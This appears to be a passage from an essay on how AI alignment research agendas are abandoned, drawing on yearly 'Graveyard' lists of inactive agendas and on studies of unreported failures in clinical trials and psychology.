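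| "MIRI youngbloods" | Work by a group of younger researchers at MIRI | A pointer to Vivek Hebbar |
| Provably beneficial AI | Build AI that is unsure what people want and learns it from them, with proofs that this benefits them | See "open agency" and Steve Omohundro's work |
| HCH | A person who can consult endless copies of herself | See QACI, a later proposal for defining an AI's goal mathematically |
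| Iterated amplification | Train a model to imitate a person helped by copies of it | Critiques and recursive reward modelling |
| Debate | Two AI systems argue before a judge | "Now called Critiques and ERO" |
| Market making | Train an AI to predict what a person would believe after hearing every argument | No successor |
| Logical inductors | Assign sensible probabilities to unproved mathematical statements | No successor |
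| Impact measures | Penalise an AI for changing the world more than its task requires | "Power aversion" |
| Quantilizers | Choose a fairly good action at random instead of the best one | No successor |
| Redwood's interpretability work | Explain what happens inside models | No successor; the entry has a question mark |
| Enabling robots to communicate their objectives | Have robots act in ways that reveal what they are trying to do | Perhaps an early form of interpretability |
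| Aligning narrowly superhuman models | Practise on tasks where a model already knows more than its supervisors | Perhaps continues as scalable oversight |
| Automated semantic interpretability | Have AI propose explanations of a model's parts as well as check them | No successor |
| Oracle AI | Build AI that only answers questions | Not really dead, since it covers nearly all work on language models |
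| Tool AI | Build AI that people use as an instrument | Roughly a language model with a particular interface |
| EleutherAI's alignment assistants | Build AI helpers for alignment researchers | Active elsewhere, but apparently not at EleutherAI |

The Graveyard does not total these endings. Nine of its 17 ideas continued in some form, counting any idea for which it lists a successor or related work that is still active, and eight did not. The robot entry would make it ten if early interpretability counts as a successor. So about half of the entries are ideas that researchers renamed, absorbed or took up elsewhere.

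Even at the time, it was doubtful that all 17 agendas were inactive. The appendices to *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety* listed provably beneficial AI in the Graveyard, but the main review said that people at CHAI, a research centre at Berkeley, were still working towards "provably beneficial systems". The Graveyard also included work on side effects and impact measures, though another part of the appendices mentioned a researcher who was studying side effects. Power aversion, the named successor to impact measures, had its own entry, which read "Present state of research unknown".

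### Quantilizers, impact measures and market making

Three of these ideas were serious technical proposals that a newcomer might still come across.

Quantilizers are a response to the danger of choosing whatever scores highest. If a score leaves out something important, the plan with the highest score may be one that exploits the omission. A quantilizer starts from the plans that a person might choose, keeps the best-scoring fraction q of them, and picks one of those at random. If γ(a) is the chance that a person would choose plan a, the quantilizer chooses it with probability

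γ(a) / q

if it is in the top fraction, and never otherwise. No plan therefore becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it would be with a person in charge.

Suppose one in every 100,000 delivery schedules written by people would cause a disaster. A quantilizer with q set to 1% would cause a disaster at most one time in 1,000, even if the faulty score puts every disastrous schedule in the top 1%. A system that always picked the highest-scoring schedule could choose a disastrous one every time.

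This protection weakens when choices are linked. If a disaster requires three particular steps and a quantilizer chooses each step separately, the disaster could be up to a million times as likely as if a person chose them. A quantilizer is also limited to plans that people might come up with, so it is unlikely to find solutions far beyond human ability.

An impact measure subtracts a penalty for side effects from an AI's score for its task. In one version, the AI receives

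R(a) − λ · average of |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(nothing)|.

R(a) is the task score for action a. Each Qᵢ measures how well the AI could achieve some other goal, either after the action or after doing nothing. The penalty grows when an action changes what the AI could do later, and λ sets the penalty's weight.

Suppose a robot scores 10 for fetching coffee by a short route that breaks a vase, and 9 for a longer route that doesn't. Breaking the vase changes the robot's ability to achieve other goals by an average of 3, because it makes many goals involving the vase impossible. The longer route changes it by 0.5. With λ at 1, subtracting these changes leaves 7 for the short route and 8.5 for the longer one, so the robot takes the longer route.

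The same penalty discourages a robot from stealing a master key, which would help it achieve many goals. This may be why the compilers named power aversion as the successor. A persistent problem is that a penalty for change can also discourage good changes. Under some versions, an AI that cured a patient could reduce its penalty by making sure the patient died anyway.

Market making, a proposal by the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, resembles debate but has only one arguer. One model forecasts what a person will believe after hearing all the arguments, and another earns rewards for finding arguments that change the forecast. Suppose the initial forecast is that an official will end up 70% sure that a city should build a tunnel. The arguer's first argument, that the tunnel could flood, lowers the forecast to 40%, and its second, that pumps are cheap, raises it to 55%. After enough training,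 the forecaster should start at about 55%, because it has learned to anticipate both arguments.

The forecast is useful only if people become more accurate as they hear more arguments. An argument with a flaw that nobody can find, like those Barnes and Christiano described for debate, could mislead the official here too.

Each proposal has a weakness that might explain why interest faded. But the Graveyard doesn't connect any of these weaknesses to the end of a proposal, so calling them the cause would be a guess.

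### How many explained themselves

The compilers complained in 2023 about the lack of common knowledge of "what is abandoned and why", but their Graveyard gives no reason why any of the 17 agendas ended.

The proponents' thinking is at least partly public for five entries: iterated amplification, HCH, debate, logical inductors and "MIRI youngbloods". The last probably refers to the private project that Kwa and his teammates discussed in 2023, since Hebbar was one of those teammates. None of these proponents published an explicit retraction.

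The proponents of the other 12 may have explained why their agendas ended. A reason can appear in a talk, near the end of a paper, or in a reply to a stranger's question. To call one of these endings quiet, someone would need to search the proponents' papers, posts and comments from their last known work onwards, and then ask them. Even then, the search could still have missed a statement. Oracle AI and tool AI had no single owner who could have announced an end.

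The number of explicit retractions among the 17 could therefore range from zero to 12. That range is too wide to show whether alignment agendas normally end quietly. Either way, a newcomer who read the Graveyard in 2023 would have found no reasons for the agendas ending.

### Ideas that came back

Some of the ideas were still active, or active again, two years later. The compilers had listed debate as renamed, but work continued under the old name. By 2025 debate had its own entry again, which listed six pieces of work.

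Automated interpretability recovered even sooner. The 2024 edition includes EleutherAI's *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, and the 2025 edition has an agenda for using AI to explain AI. The 2025 edition also lists four pieces of work from that year under "mild optimisation", which aims to make AI settle for good results instead of the best possible ones, as quantilizers do.

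A student who took the 2023 list as a guide to what had failed would have avoided at least one agenda that was about to make progress. But these revivals don't show that anyone had wrongly given up on the ideas, because work on debate never stopped and the later work on mild optimisation may owe little to quantilizers.

### The lists of 2024 and 2025

The later Graveyards are much shorter, with five main entries in 2024 and two in 2025. The real numbers may be higher, because copies of these web pages can lose entries that contain links.

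It would be a mistake to conclude that fewer agendas are ending. The 2023 Graveyard gathered ideas that had faded over many years, whereas in 2024 the compilers worked from the previous year's list of live agendas. The kind of entry changed as well. In 2023, 14 of the 17 entries named an idea and three named the work of a particular organisation. All five entries in 2024 named an organisation or its work:

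- The Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre, had closed that year.
- Some members of MIRI's former agent foundations team were continuing to work on alignment elsewhere. In 2025 agent foundations was still a live agenda, with ten pieces of work from the field as a whole.
- "Old-school OpenAI" covered the company's AGI Readiness team, the name of its Superalignment team, and 14 people, including Sutskever and Leike.
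- David Krueger's laboratory at Cambridge was inactive, but the same edition listed his laboratory at Mila, a research institute in Montreal, as live. The entry seems to record a move.
- The Alignment of Complex Systems group had stopped studying how language models interact. In 2023 the compilers had estimated that four people worked on this, with about $300,000. The 2024 list doesn't explain why they stopped.

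The last of these looks most like the end of a specific line of research, and the list has the least information about it.

Arb Research listed two inactive agendas in 2025, "Half of FAIR including JEPA" and "Science of Evals". FAIR is Meta's fundamental research laboratory, and JEPA is an AI design that predicts the gist of what comes next instead of every detail. The science of evals aims to make tests of AI models more rigorous. The compilers added "but see" to that entry and, in the same edition, included better rigour among the aims of a live agenda called "Other evals", so this work had at least partly moved to another category.

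Agendas on the separate list for those with no public output are even harder to interpret, because similar work may continue under another name. In 2024 the list included Anthropic's work on externalised reasoning oversight, which aimed to make models reason in plain English so that people could check the reasoning for signs of danger. The 2023 edition had credited this agenda with two pieces of work. In 2025 it was on neither list, but a live agenda with a very similar aim, "chain of thought monitoring", had 17 pieces of work.

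In 2025 the compilers listed Coordinal Research, a startup that wanted to automate safety research, as having no public output but otherwise active. They named a founder who had left that October. In 2026 his former partner wound the company down and published his reasons, which included a lack of funding, trying to do too many jobs alone, and competition from AI companies that built similar tools faster. These are good reasons to be wary of starting such a company, but they don't show that AI cannot automate safety research.

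The lists also miss cases where one organisation ends its work on an agenda but others continue. Google DeepMind's interpretability team deprioritised sparse autoencoders in 2025, but that year's edition lists 44 pieces of work under the wider agenda, more than under almost any other. That agenda was rightly absent from the Graveyard, so a count of inactive agendas leaves out the deprioritisation that outsiders noticed most.

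### Errors and who corrects them

Readers have found mistakes in every edition. Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain produces social instincts and how AI might copy them, was the only person listed under his agenda in 2023. The 2024 edition left him out, and the compilers restored the entry after he pointed this out in a comment. If he had said nothing, his agenda would have seemed to end that year.

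Another reader questioned the 2024 entry that listed the "name" of OpenAI's Superalignment team as inactive. The reader thought the whole team was gone, and had seen no new work from OpenAI on its automated alignment researcher. One of the compilers replied that another OpenAI team was continuing related work and that others in the field were still pursuing the agenda. The reader agreed about the agenda and dropped the objection. Their disagreement was mostly about whether the entry referred to a name, a team or a line of research.

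The lists of critiques, where a newcomer might look for reasons to doubt an agenda, also contain errors. One commenter noted that the compilers had listed a comment by Soares as a critique of "guaranteed safe AI", an approach that seeks mathematical guarantees about what an AI does. Soares had been trying to summarise the approach. The commenter had copied this correction from a comment on the 2023 edition.

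The most worrying errors appeared in 2025. A reader from AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, found that three of the company's works were listed with correct links but invented titles. A listed critique of the company's approach did not seem to exist, and its web address looked like a placeholder written by a language model. The compilers had used language models to collect and sort links, and said they had watched the results closely. The reader did not know how many other entries had the same problem.

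In the AE Studio and Byrnes cases, people noticed the error because they were still doing the work. An abandoned agenda may have nobody left to read its entry, so mistakes in the Graveyard are probably less likely to be corrected than mistakes about active research.

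## Studies of disclosed failure in other sciences

The yearly lists record which agendas have gone inactive, but not what other researchers did after an agenda ended, whether or not they were told. No study in AI safety appears to have compared announced endings with silent ones. The closest evidence comes from medicine and psychology, where researchers have measured how drug companies respond when a rival's project fails, how many clinical trials stop without published results, and how often scientists admit they no longer believe their own findings.

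### How drug companies react to a rival's failure

In Akcigit and Liu's model, firms hide their dead ends from each other. Real drug companies find this hard once they start human trials, because they have to register the trials, and investors and competitors follow the news. *Trials and Terminations* (Krieger, 2021) uses these records to study whether a company becomes more likely to stop its own project after a rival's fails.

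He followed 10,639 projects between 1997 and 2014, each consisting of one drug for one disease. All had reached phase II, when a company first seriously tests whether a drug works in patients. Only about 16% of projects that reach this stage win approval in the United States, so the companies had good reason to learn from each other's results.

Krieger sorted the rivals by how closely they resembled each project. Two drugs share a mechanism if they act on the same molecule in the body in the same way, for example by blocking it. He then compared projects in the six months after a rival's failure with projects of the same age, for the same disease, whose rivals had not just failed. His model multiplies the usual rate of stopping, r₀, by a factor that depends on the type of failure:

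r = r₀ × e^β.

For a rival with the same disease and the same mechanism, β was 0.739, which slightly more than doubles the rate.

| The rival's failed project | Effect on the rate of stopping |
|---|---|
| Same disease, same mechanism | Up 109% |
| Different disease, same mechanism | Up 17% |
| Same disease, different mechanism | No clear change |

In an average quarter, companies officially stopped about 12 of every 1,000 projects. If that is the usual rate, they would stop about 25 of every 1,000 after the closest kind of failure and 14 after a failure of the same mechanism in another disease. A company whose drug used a different mechanism lost a competitor but learned little about its own drug. On average it carried on as before, but it became less likely to stop if few other projects targeted the disease.

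In one of Krieger's examples, the company Incyte announced in 2018 that a cancer drug that blocked an enzyme called IDO had failed. NewLink Genetics then stopped a melanoma trial of its own IDO drug and cited Incyte's failure as context. Bristol-Myers ended three trials of another IDO drug, which it had acquired by buying a company for $1.25 billion.

Similar drugs might also fail at about the same time for the same reason, without either company learning from the other. Krieger checked for this by looking only at younger projects, most of which could not yet have finished their first phase II trial, and the results barely changed. He also found that companies were no more likely than usual to stop projects in the months before a rival's announcement, so they were probably responding to the news itself.

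He estimates that without this learning there would have been 129 fewer terminations, about 5% of the total, and companies would have spent another 1,683 project-quarters on phase II trials. He also estimates that it freed more than $2 billion for other research. But he cannot tell whether the companies were right to stop, and some of the 129 terminations may have been false abandonment.

Knowing why a drug failed should help a company avoid this mistake. Krieger cites a review of 142 projects at AstraZeneca, which found that about half of the safety failures in clinical trials came from the drug's intended target in the body and the other half from unintended effects elsewhere. A problem with the target threatens every drug that shares the mechanism, while an unintended effect may be limited to one compound. A rival that hears only that a drug was unsafe cannot tell which kind of failure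 occurred.

Krieger's study does not show whether companies make better decisions when they know why a project failed. He compared failures announced in a press release with failures disclosed elsewhere, such as in financial filings, and found no significant difference in how rivals responded. But a press release may include little about the cause, and companies pay specialist services to find the other disclosures. Detailed results can take years to appear in a journal, if they appear at all.

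*The Impact of Failure and Success Experience on Drug Development* modelled the chance that a biotechnology project would fail, given earlier failures and successes. It concluded that companies pay too little attention to less conspicuous failures, which they could study before making a more expensive mistake.

Companies responded less when they had better evidence of their own. Projects in phase III, the larger trials that come before approval, showed no clear response to a rival's failure in phase II. Alignment groups rarely have anything as informative as a completed phase II trial, so news from a respected group may influence them more. The reaction to the DeepMind team's announcement about sparse autoencoders may be an example.

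Companies' responses also depended on how many rivals remained. After a drug with the same mechanism failed in a different disease, companies' rate of stopping rose by about 85% if five or fewer similar projects remained. If more remained, the rate barely changed, perhaps because companies expected further results soon and preferred to wait for them. Many alignment agendas have only a handful of groups. When one leaves, the others may have few further results to wait for, and they could give its departure more weight than the evidence deserves.

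Krieger warns that companies may crowd into a promising area together and then leave it together. This could make sense for each company but leave the industry testing too few different ideas, so he suggests that governments subsidise unusual lines of research. Zollman's simulated researchers ran a similar risk when they all saw the same discouraging results. Krieger did not measure this loss of variety, but his data show that real organisations abandon projects partly because others have failed.

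Regular disclosure also changes what silence means. Silence discourages the firms in Akcigit and Liu's model, but Krieger points out that in clinical trials a lack of news may be encouraging, because failures are hard to hide.

Even so, companies quietly abandon some drug projects, neither officially stopping them nor advancing them. Krieger calls these "zombie projects". Among projects that he could follow to an outcome or for eight years, companies officially stopped 37%. The figure rose to 51% when he also counted projects with no further reported development. By this wider definition, more than a quarter of the projects that ended did so without an official announcement, even though the drug industry has far stricter disclosure rules than alignment does.

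The pattern in Krieger's results probably applies to alignment better than the effect sizes do. People working on the same method for the same purpose plausibly respond most to its failure. But a drug project has a named target, a named disease and often a clear end date, whereas alignment researchers can disagree about whether two agendas share a mechanism. It is debatable, for example, whether the DeepMind team's test of sparse autoencoders also counted against the related methods that Anthropic kept using.

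Drug companies also have a stronger financial reason to reconsider promptly, because estimates of the average cost of a phase II trial range from $13 million to $80 million. Two researchers with a modest grant can ignore bad news for much longer.

### How many trials stop and how many are published

Krieger could study only failures that someone had disclosed or that a database had recorded. To count the trials that go unreported, researchers need a list made before anyone knows the results. Ethics committees have such a list because they must approve a trial before it begins.

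Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues (2014), in *Prevalence, Characteristics, and Publication of Discontinued Randomized Trials*, followed 1,017 randomised trials (which assign people to treatments by chance) that six committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada had approved between 2000 and 2003. The team read the committees' files, searched journals and trial registers, and wrote to investigators when a trial's fate was still unclear. Half of the trials had at least 11.6 years in which to finish and publish.

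Of these trials, 253 (25%) stopped early. *Learning from failure*, the study's published plan, had predicted between 10% and 20%. The researchers counted a trial as discontinued if its investigators gave a reason for stopping it. If the reason was unclear or was poor recruitment, they counted the trial if it had enrolled less than 90% of the people it needed.

*Nonregistration, discontinuation, and nonpublication of randomized trials* (Speich, Gryaznov and colleagues, 2022) repeated the earlier study with 326 trials approved in 2012, this time including some from the United Kingdom. The table gives the reasons for stopping in both studies and how many stopped trials led to a full journal article.

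| Reason for stopping | Approved 2000–2003 | Of these, published | Approved 2012 | Of these, published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too few participants | 101 | 40 | 36 | 21 |
| Administrative or strategic | 39 | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Treatment unlikely to prove useful | 37 | 18 | 16 | 11 |
| Harm | 24 | 12 | 6 | 5 |
| Clear benefit | 9 | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| Evidence from elsewhere | 8 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Lack of money | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
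| Other or unknown | 30 | 24 | 27 | 19 |
| Total | 253 | 113 | 98 | 66 |

In the first study, about a quarter of the trials (61 of 253) stopped because the treatment looked useless or harmful. Another 145 stopped because they lacked participants or money, or for administrative reasons such as a change in company strategy or an investigator moving to a new job. An early end was therefore usually not evidence against the treatment. Similarly, an alignment agenda ending when its team closes or its leader changes employer isn't necessarily evidence against the agenda, although nobody knows how common each reason is in alignment.

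Fifty-five per cent of the discontinued trials never led to a full journal article, compared with 34% of the completed ones. Investigators published all nine trials that stopped early because the treatment was clearly working, but only half of those that stopped because of harm. A doctor who relied on journals would therefore have had too favourable a view of the treatments.

The ethics committees often weren't told either. Their files recorded the early ending of only 96 of the 253 trials. Kasenda and colleagues learned about 72 of the others only by writing to the investigators.

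Trials that stopped for lack of participants had typically enrolled about 41% of their target. That was usually too few to answer the original question, but other researchers could have combined the results with those of similar trials. A half-finished alignment experiment may be harder to reuse, because research groups seldom run the same test in the same way.

In the second study, 30% of the trials approved in 2012 ended early, similar to the 28% of earlier trials involving patients. But 67% of the discontinued trials led to a journal article, up from 45%. Medical journals had begun to require registration in 2005, and laws in several places later required investigators to register trials and make the results available.

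These rules may have helped, but the two studies had no comparison group to separate the rules' effect from other changes over the decade. The registers did make more results available. Of the 32 discontinued trials without a journal article, 19 had results in a register, which left only 13 of the 98 with results in neither place.

Companies posted results in the registers far more often than academics did. Speich and colleagues found registered results for 84% of trials sponsored by industry but only 16% of those sponsored by investigators, who often work at universities and hospitals. Among trials with no journal article, companies had posted results for 26 of 33 and investigators for two of 37. Many alignment groups are nonprofits or academic teams, which probably have more in common with the investigators, so many entries in a voluntary register of alignment agendas might never receive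 a result.

Publication can also be much worse in some specialties. *Analysis of the discontinuation and nonpublication of neurooncological randomized clinical trials* found articles for seven of 57 discontinued trials and 65 of 82 completed ones. *Discontinuation and nonpublication analysis of chronic pain randomized controlled trials* found no data on ClinicalTrials.gov, the main American register, for 90 of 112 discontinued trials.

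Some of the difference comes from how researchers searched. *Evidence Gaps in Total Hip Arthroplasty*, a study of hip replacement trials, warns that register entries may be out of date and can be hard to match to articles. Speich and colleagues started from approved protocols, searched several registers and journal databases, and surveyed investigators when a trial's status was unclear. This allowed them to find results that a search of one register would miss.

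Missing results can also mean that a team is slow. *Publication of Results of Registered Trials With Published Study Protocols, 2011-2022* looked for the results of 308 trials with published protocols and found none for 87. The researchers emailed the teams and learned that 26 manuscripts were still in preparation and ten were under review, so an outsider who had counted all 87 trials as abandoned would have been wrong about many of them.

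None of these percentages can be applied to alignment research. A clinical trial has an approval date, a planned number of participants and a main outcome that its investigators chose in advance, so an outsider can tell when a result is missing. An alignment agenda usually has none of these, and a group can change its method, aim and standard of success over several years without anyone ever expecting a final report.

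Quiet abandonment may well be at least as common in alignment, where no law or journal requires a group to report an ending, but this is only an inference. A funder could test it by asking every recipient of its alignment grants from one year what became of the work, and checking which answers were already public. It would use its grant files as the studies in medicine used ethics committees' files.

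### Why researchers keep their doubts private

Studies of missing trials reveal little about what the investigators were thinking, but psychologists have asked researchers directly. In 2016 the psychologist Dana Carney, who had studied expansive postures called "power poses", posted a statement that she no longer believed in their effects and disclosed new details about how she had done the research. *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* (Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues, 2021) describes the Loss-of-Confidence Project, which her example inspired.

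The project invited psychologists to write publicly about a published finding of their own that they no longer trusted. It accepted only cases in which the researcher took responsibility for a mistake in the theory or method, and excluded researchers who had lost faith only because others failed to reproduce the result. The organisers wanted the cases that were hardest to admit, so they offered contributors co-authorship of a published paper.

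The final paper contained thirteen statements, seven of which arrived after the organisers had circulated a draft. The project's website had received about 4,700 page views. The organisers had feared that nobody would contribute, so they could count this as a success, but their anonymous survey suggested how many people had stayed silent.

Of the 316 scientists who answered, 44% had lost confidence in at least one of their findings, and another 14% were unsure whether they had. Those who had lost confidence described the case they felt most responsible for. Only 17% of these cases (about 24 of roughly 139) were on the public record. About 12% of all respondents, or some 38 people, had a case that would have met the project's strict rules.

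The people who had not gone public could choose several reasons:

- 68% were not sure enough that the finding was wrong.
- 46% thought a statement was unnecessary because the finding had attracted little attention.
- 33% worried about hurting their co-authors' feelings.
- 25% had no suitable place to publish a statement, and 25% were unsure how to express it.
- 24% worried about how other people would see it.

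People therefore gave uncertainty as a reason much more often than fear for their reputation, though they may not have been willing to give every reason. Uncertainty is probably a common reason in alignment too, but Redwood and the DeepMind team showed that a group can publish a failure without being sure of the cause.

Believing that nobody cares about a finding is also a weak reason to stay silent. The 13 studies had between nine and 740 citations each. An author may not know who is about to rely on an obscure result, and in alignment that person could be a student choosing a first project.

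Some of the statements contain information that nobody else could have supplied. Christopher Chabris had reported that chess masters recognise positions better with the right half of the brain. He disclosed that he and his co-author had analysed the data in many ways and published the most favourable result. They had tried several rules for removing outliers and picked an uncommon one that supported their hypothesis, and readers of the original article would have seen only that rule.

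Outsiders can find an error when they have the materials. Ben Jones and Lisa DeBruine published a study about hormones and women's preferences for makeup, along with the data and code. A colleague who planned to use these in a workshop noticed that the statistical model left out some of the variation between people. When Jones and DeBruine corrected the model, their main effect was no longer statistically significant, and they asked the journal to retract the article. Other researchers similarly corrected the theorem about debate by working through a published proof.

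The survey has a serious sampling problem. The organisers advertised it through mailing lists, Twitter and Facebook groups, several of them for people interested in research methods. Scientists with doubts about their own work were probably more likely to answer, which would make the 44% figure too high. The 17% figure for those who went public might also be too high, since people in these groups may value openness more than most. Rohrer and colleagues advise caution with the exact figures.

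In the survey, 52% of respondents named questionable research practices, such as reporting only the analyses that worked, as the main reason they lost confidence in a finding. An alignment researcher whose agenda disappoints, by contrast, may have done nothing wrong, so announcing it should be less embarrassing. But it may also seem less necessary, because every paper on the agenda could still be correct. The survey is therefore good evidence that researchers often keep their doubts private, but it is little evidence of how often alignment researchers would disclose theirs.

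### What an admission costs

A quarter of the silent respondents worried about how others would see them, and studies of retracted papers offer some evidence on whether that worry was justified. *The Retraction Penalty* (Lu, Jin and colleagues, 2013) examined how the retraction of one paper affects citations to a researcher's earlier work. Those citations fell by an average of 6.9% a year relative to closely matched papers by other people, but there was no such loss when researchers had reported the error themselves.

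That contrast may overstate the benefit of admitting an error. Authors who report themselves have usually made an honest mistake, while other retractions include fraud, so readers may be punishing the fraud rather than the failure to confess. To isolate that benefit, researchers would have to compare similar honest mistakes, some reported by their authors and others exposed by someone else.

Research on scientists' careers supports this caution. Krieger's doctoral thesis, *Essays on learning and strategy in research and development* (2017), includes a study of how retractions damage individual reputations. Krieger found that the penalty depended on the scientist's prominence and on whether the retraction involved misconduct. The average penalty for all retractions is therefore a poor guide to how much an honest admission would harm a particular person's reputation.

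These results are mildly reassuring for an alignment researcher, because abandoning an agenda is more like honest error than misconduct. Psychologists reacted positively to Carney and others who corrected themselves, much as one reader did to Redwood, and Rohrer and colleagues think fears about reputation may be exaggerated. But these are a few well-known cases, and people who expected a hostile reception may have kept quiet.

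Citations also measure only one kind of harm from admitting failure. A small nonprofit that announces the failure of its only agenda may have nothing left to show its funders, whereas a scientist with 50 papers can lose one and still have the rest to show an employer. Citations don't measure the time an admission takes, either. Rohrer and colleagues point out that researchers who correct old work have less time for new projects, which usually earn them more credit.

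### Workshops for failed work in machine learning

Machine learning researchers have tried to reward admissions of failure by creating a place to publish them. The ML Retrospectives workshop, first held at NeurIPS in 2019, invited researchers to reflect on their own earlier papers, including flaws they had left out and claims they no longer believed. It ran again in 2020 but does not seem to have continued for long afterward.

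A second series, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", began at NeurIPS in 2020 and has lasted longer than the first, with an edition at the ICLR conference in 2025. It asks for papers that investigate why a promising idea did not work as hoped. Both series were small compared with their host conferences, which accept thousands of papers. Nobody knows how many researchers had a failure to report, so the share of failures the series captured cannot be calculated from the number of papers they accepted.

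Researchers writing a retrospective had to criticise work for which they had already received credit, as in the Loss-of-Confidence Project. For "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", they could describe a new experiment instead, so they did not have to take anything back. This may help to explain why the second series lasted longer, but the organisers' time and enthusiasm could explain it equally well.

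In the psychology survey, only a quarter of the people who had kept quiet said they had no suitable outlet. Most had doubts that a workshop would not remove. Alignment researchers need a special venue even less, since they can post on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum in an afternoon. Redwood, Ought and Christiano all discussed disappointing results in online posts. A workshop could still give researchers a deadline, reviewers and a publication to list on a job application.

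Disclosing a failure in a separate venue also leaves the original work unchanged. In the survey, people who had disclosed publicly mostly did so in a later publication, a conference talk or a social media post, none of which was directly linked to the original article. Rohrer and colleagues give the example of a German weekly newspaper that, in January 2018, cited a finding as though it still stood, although a later article had corrected it. The journalist published a correction within a month, but only after someone had alerted her.
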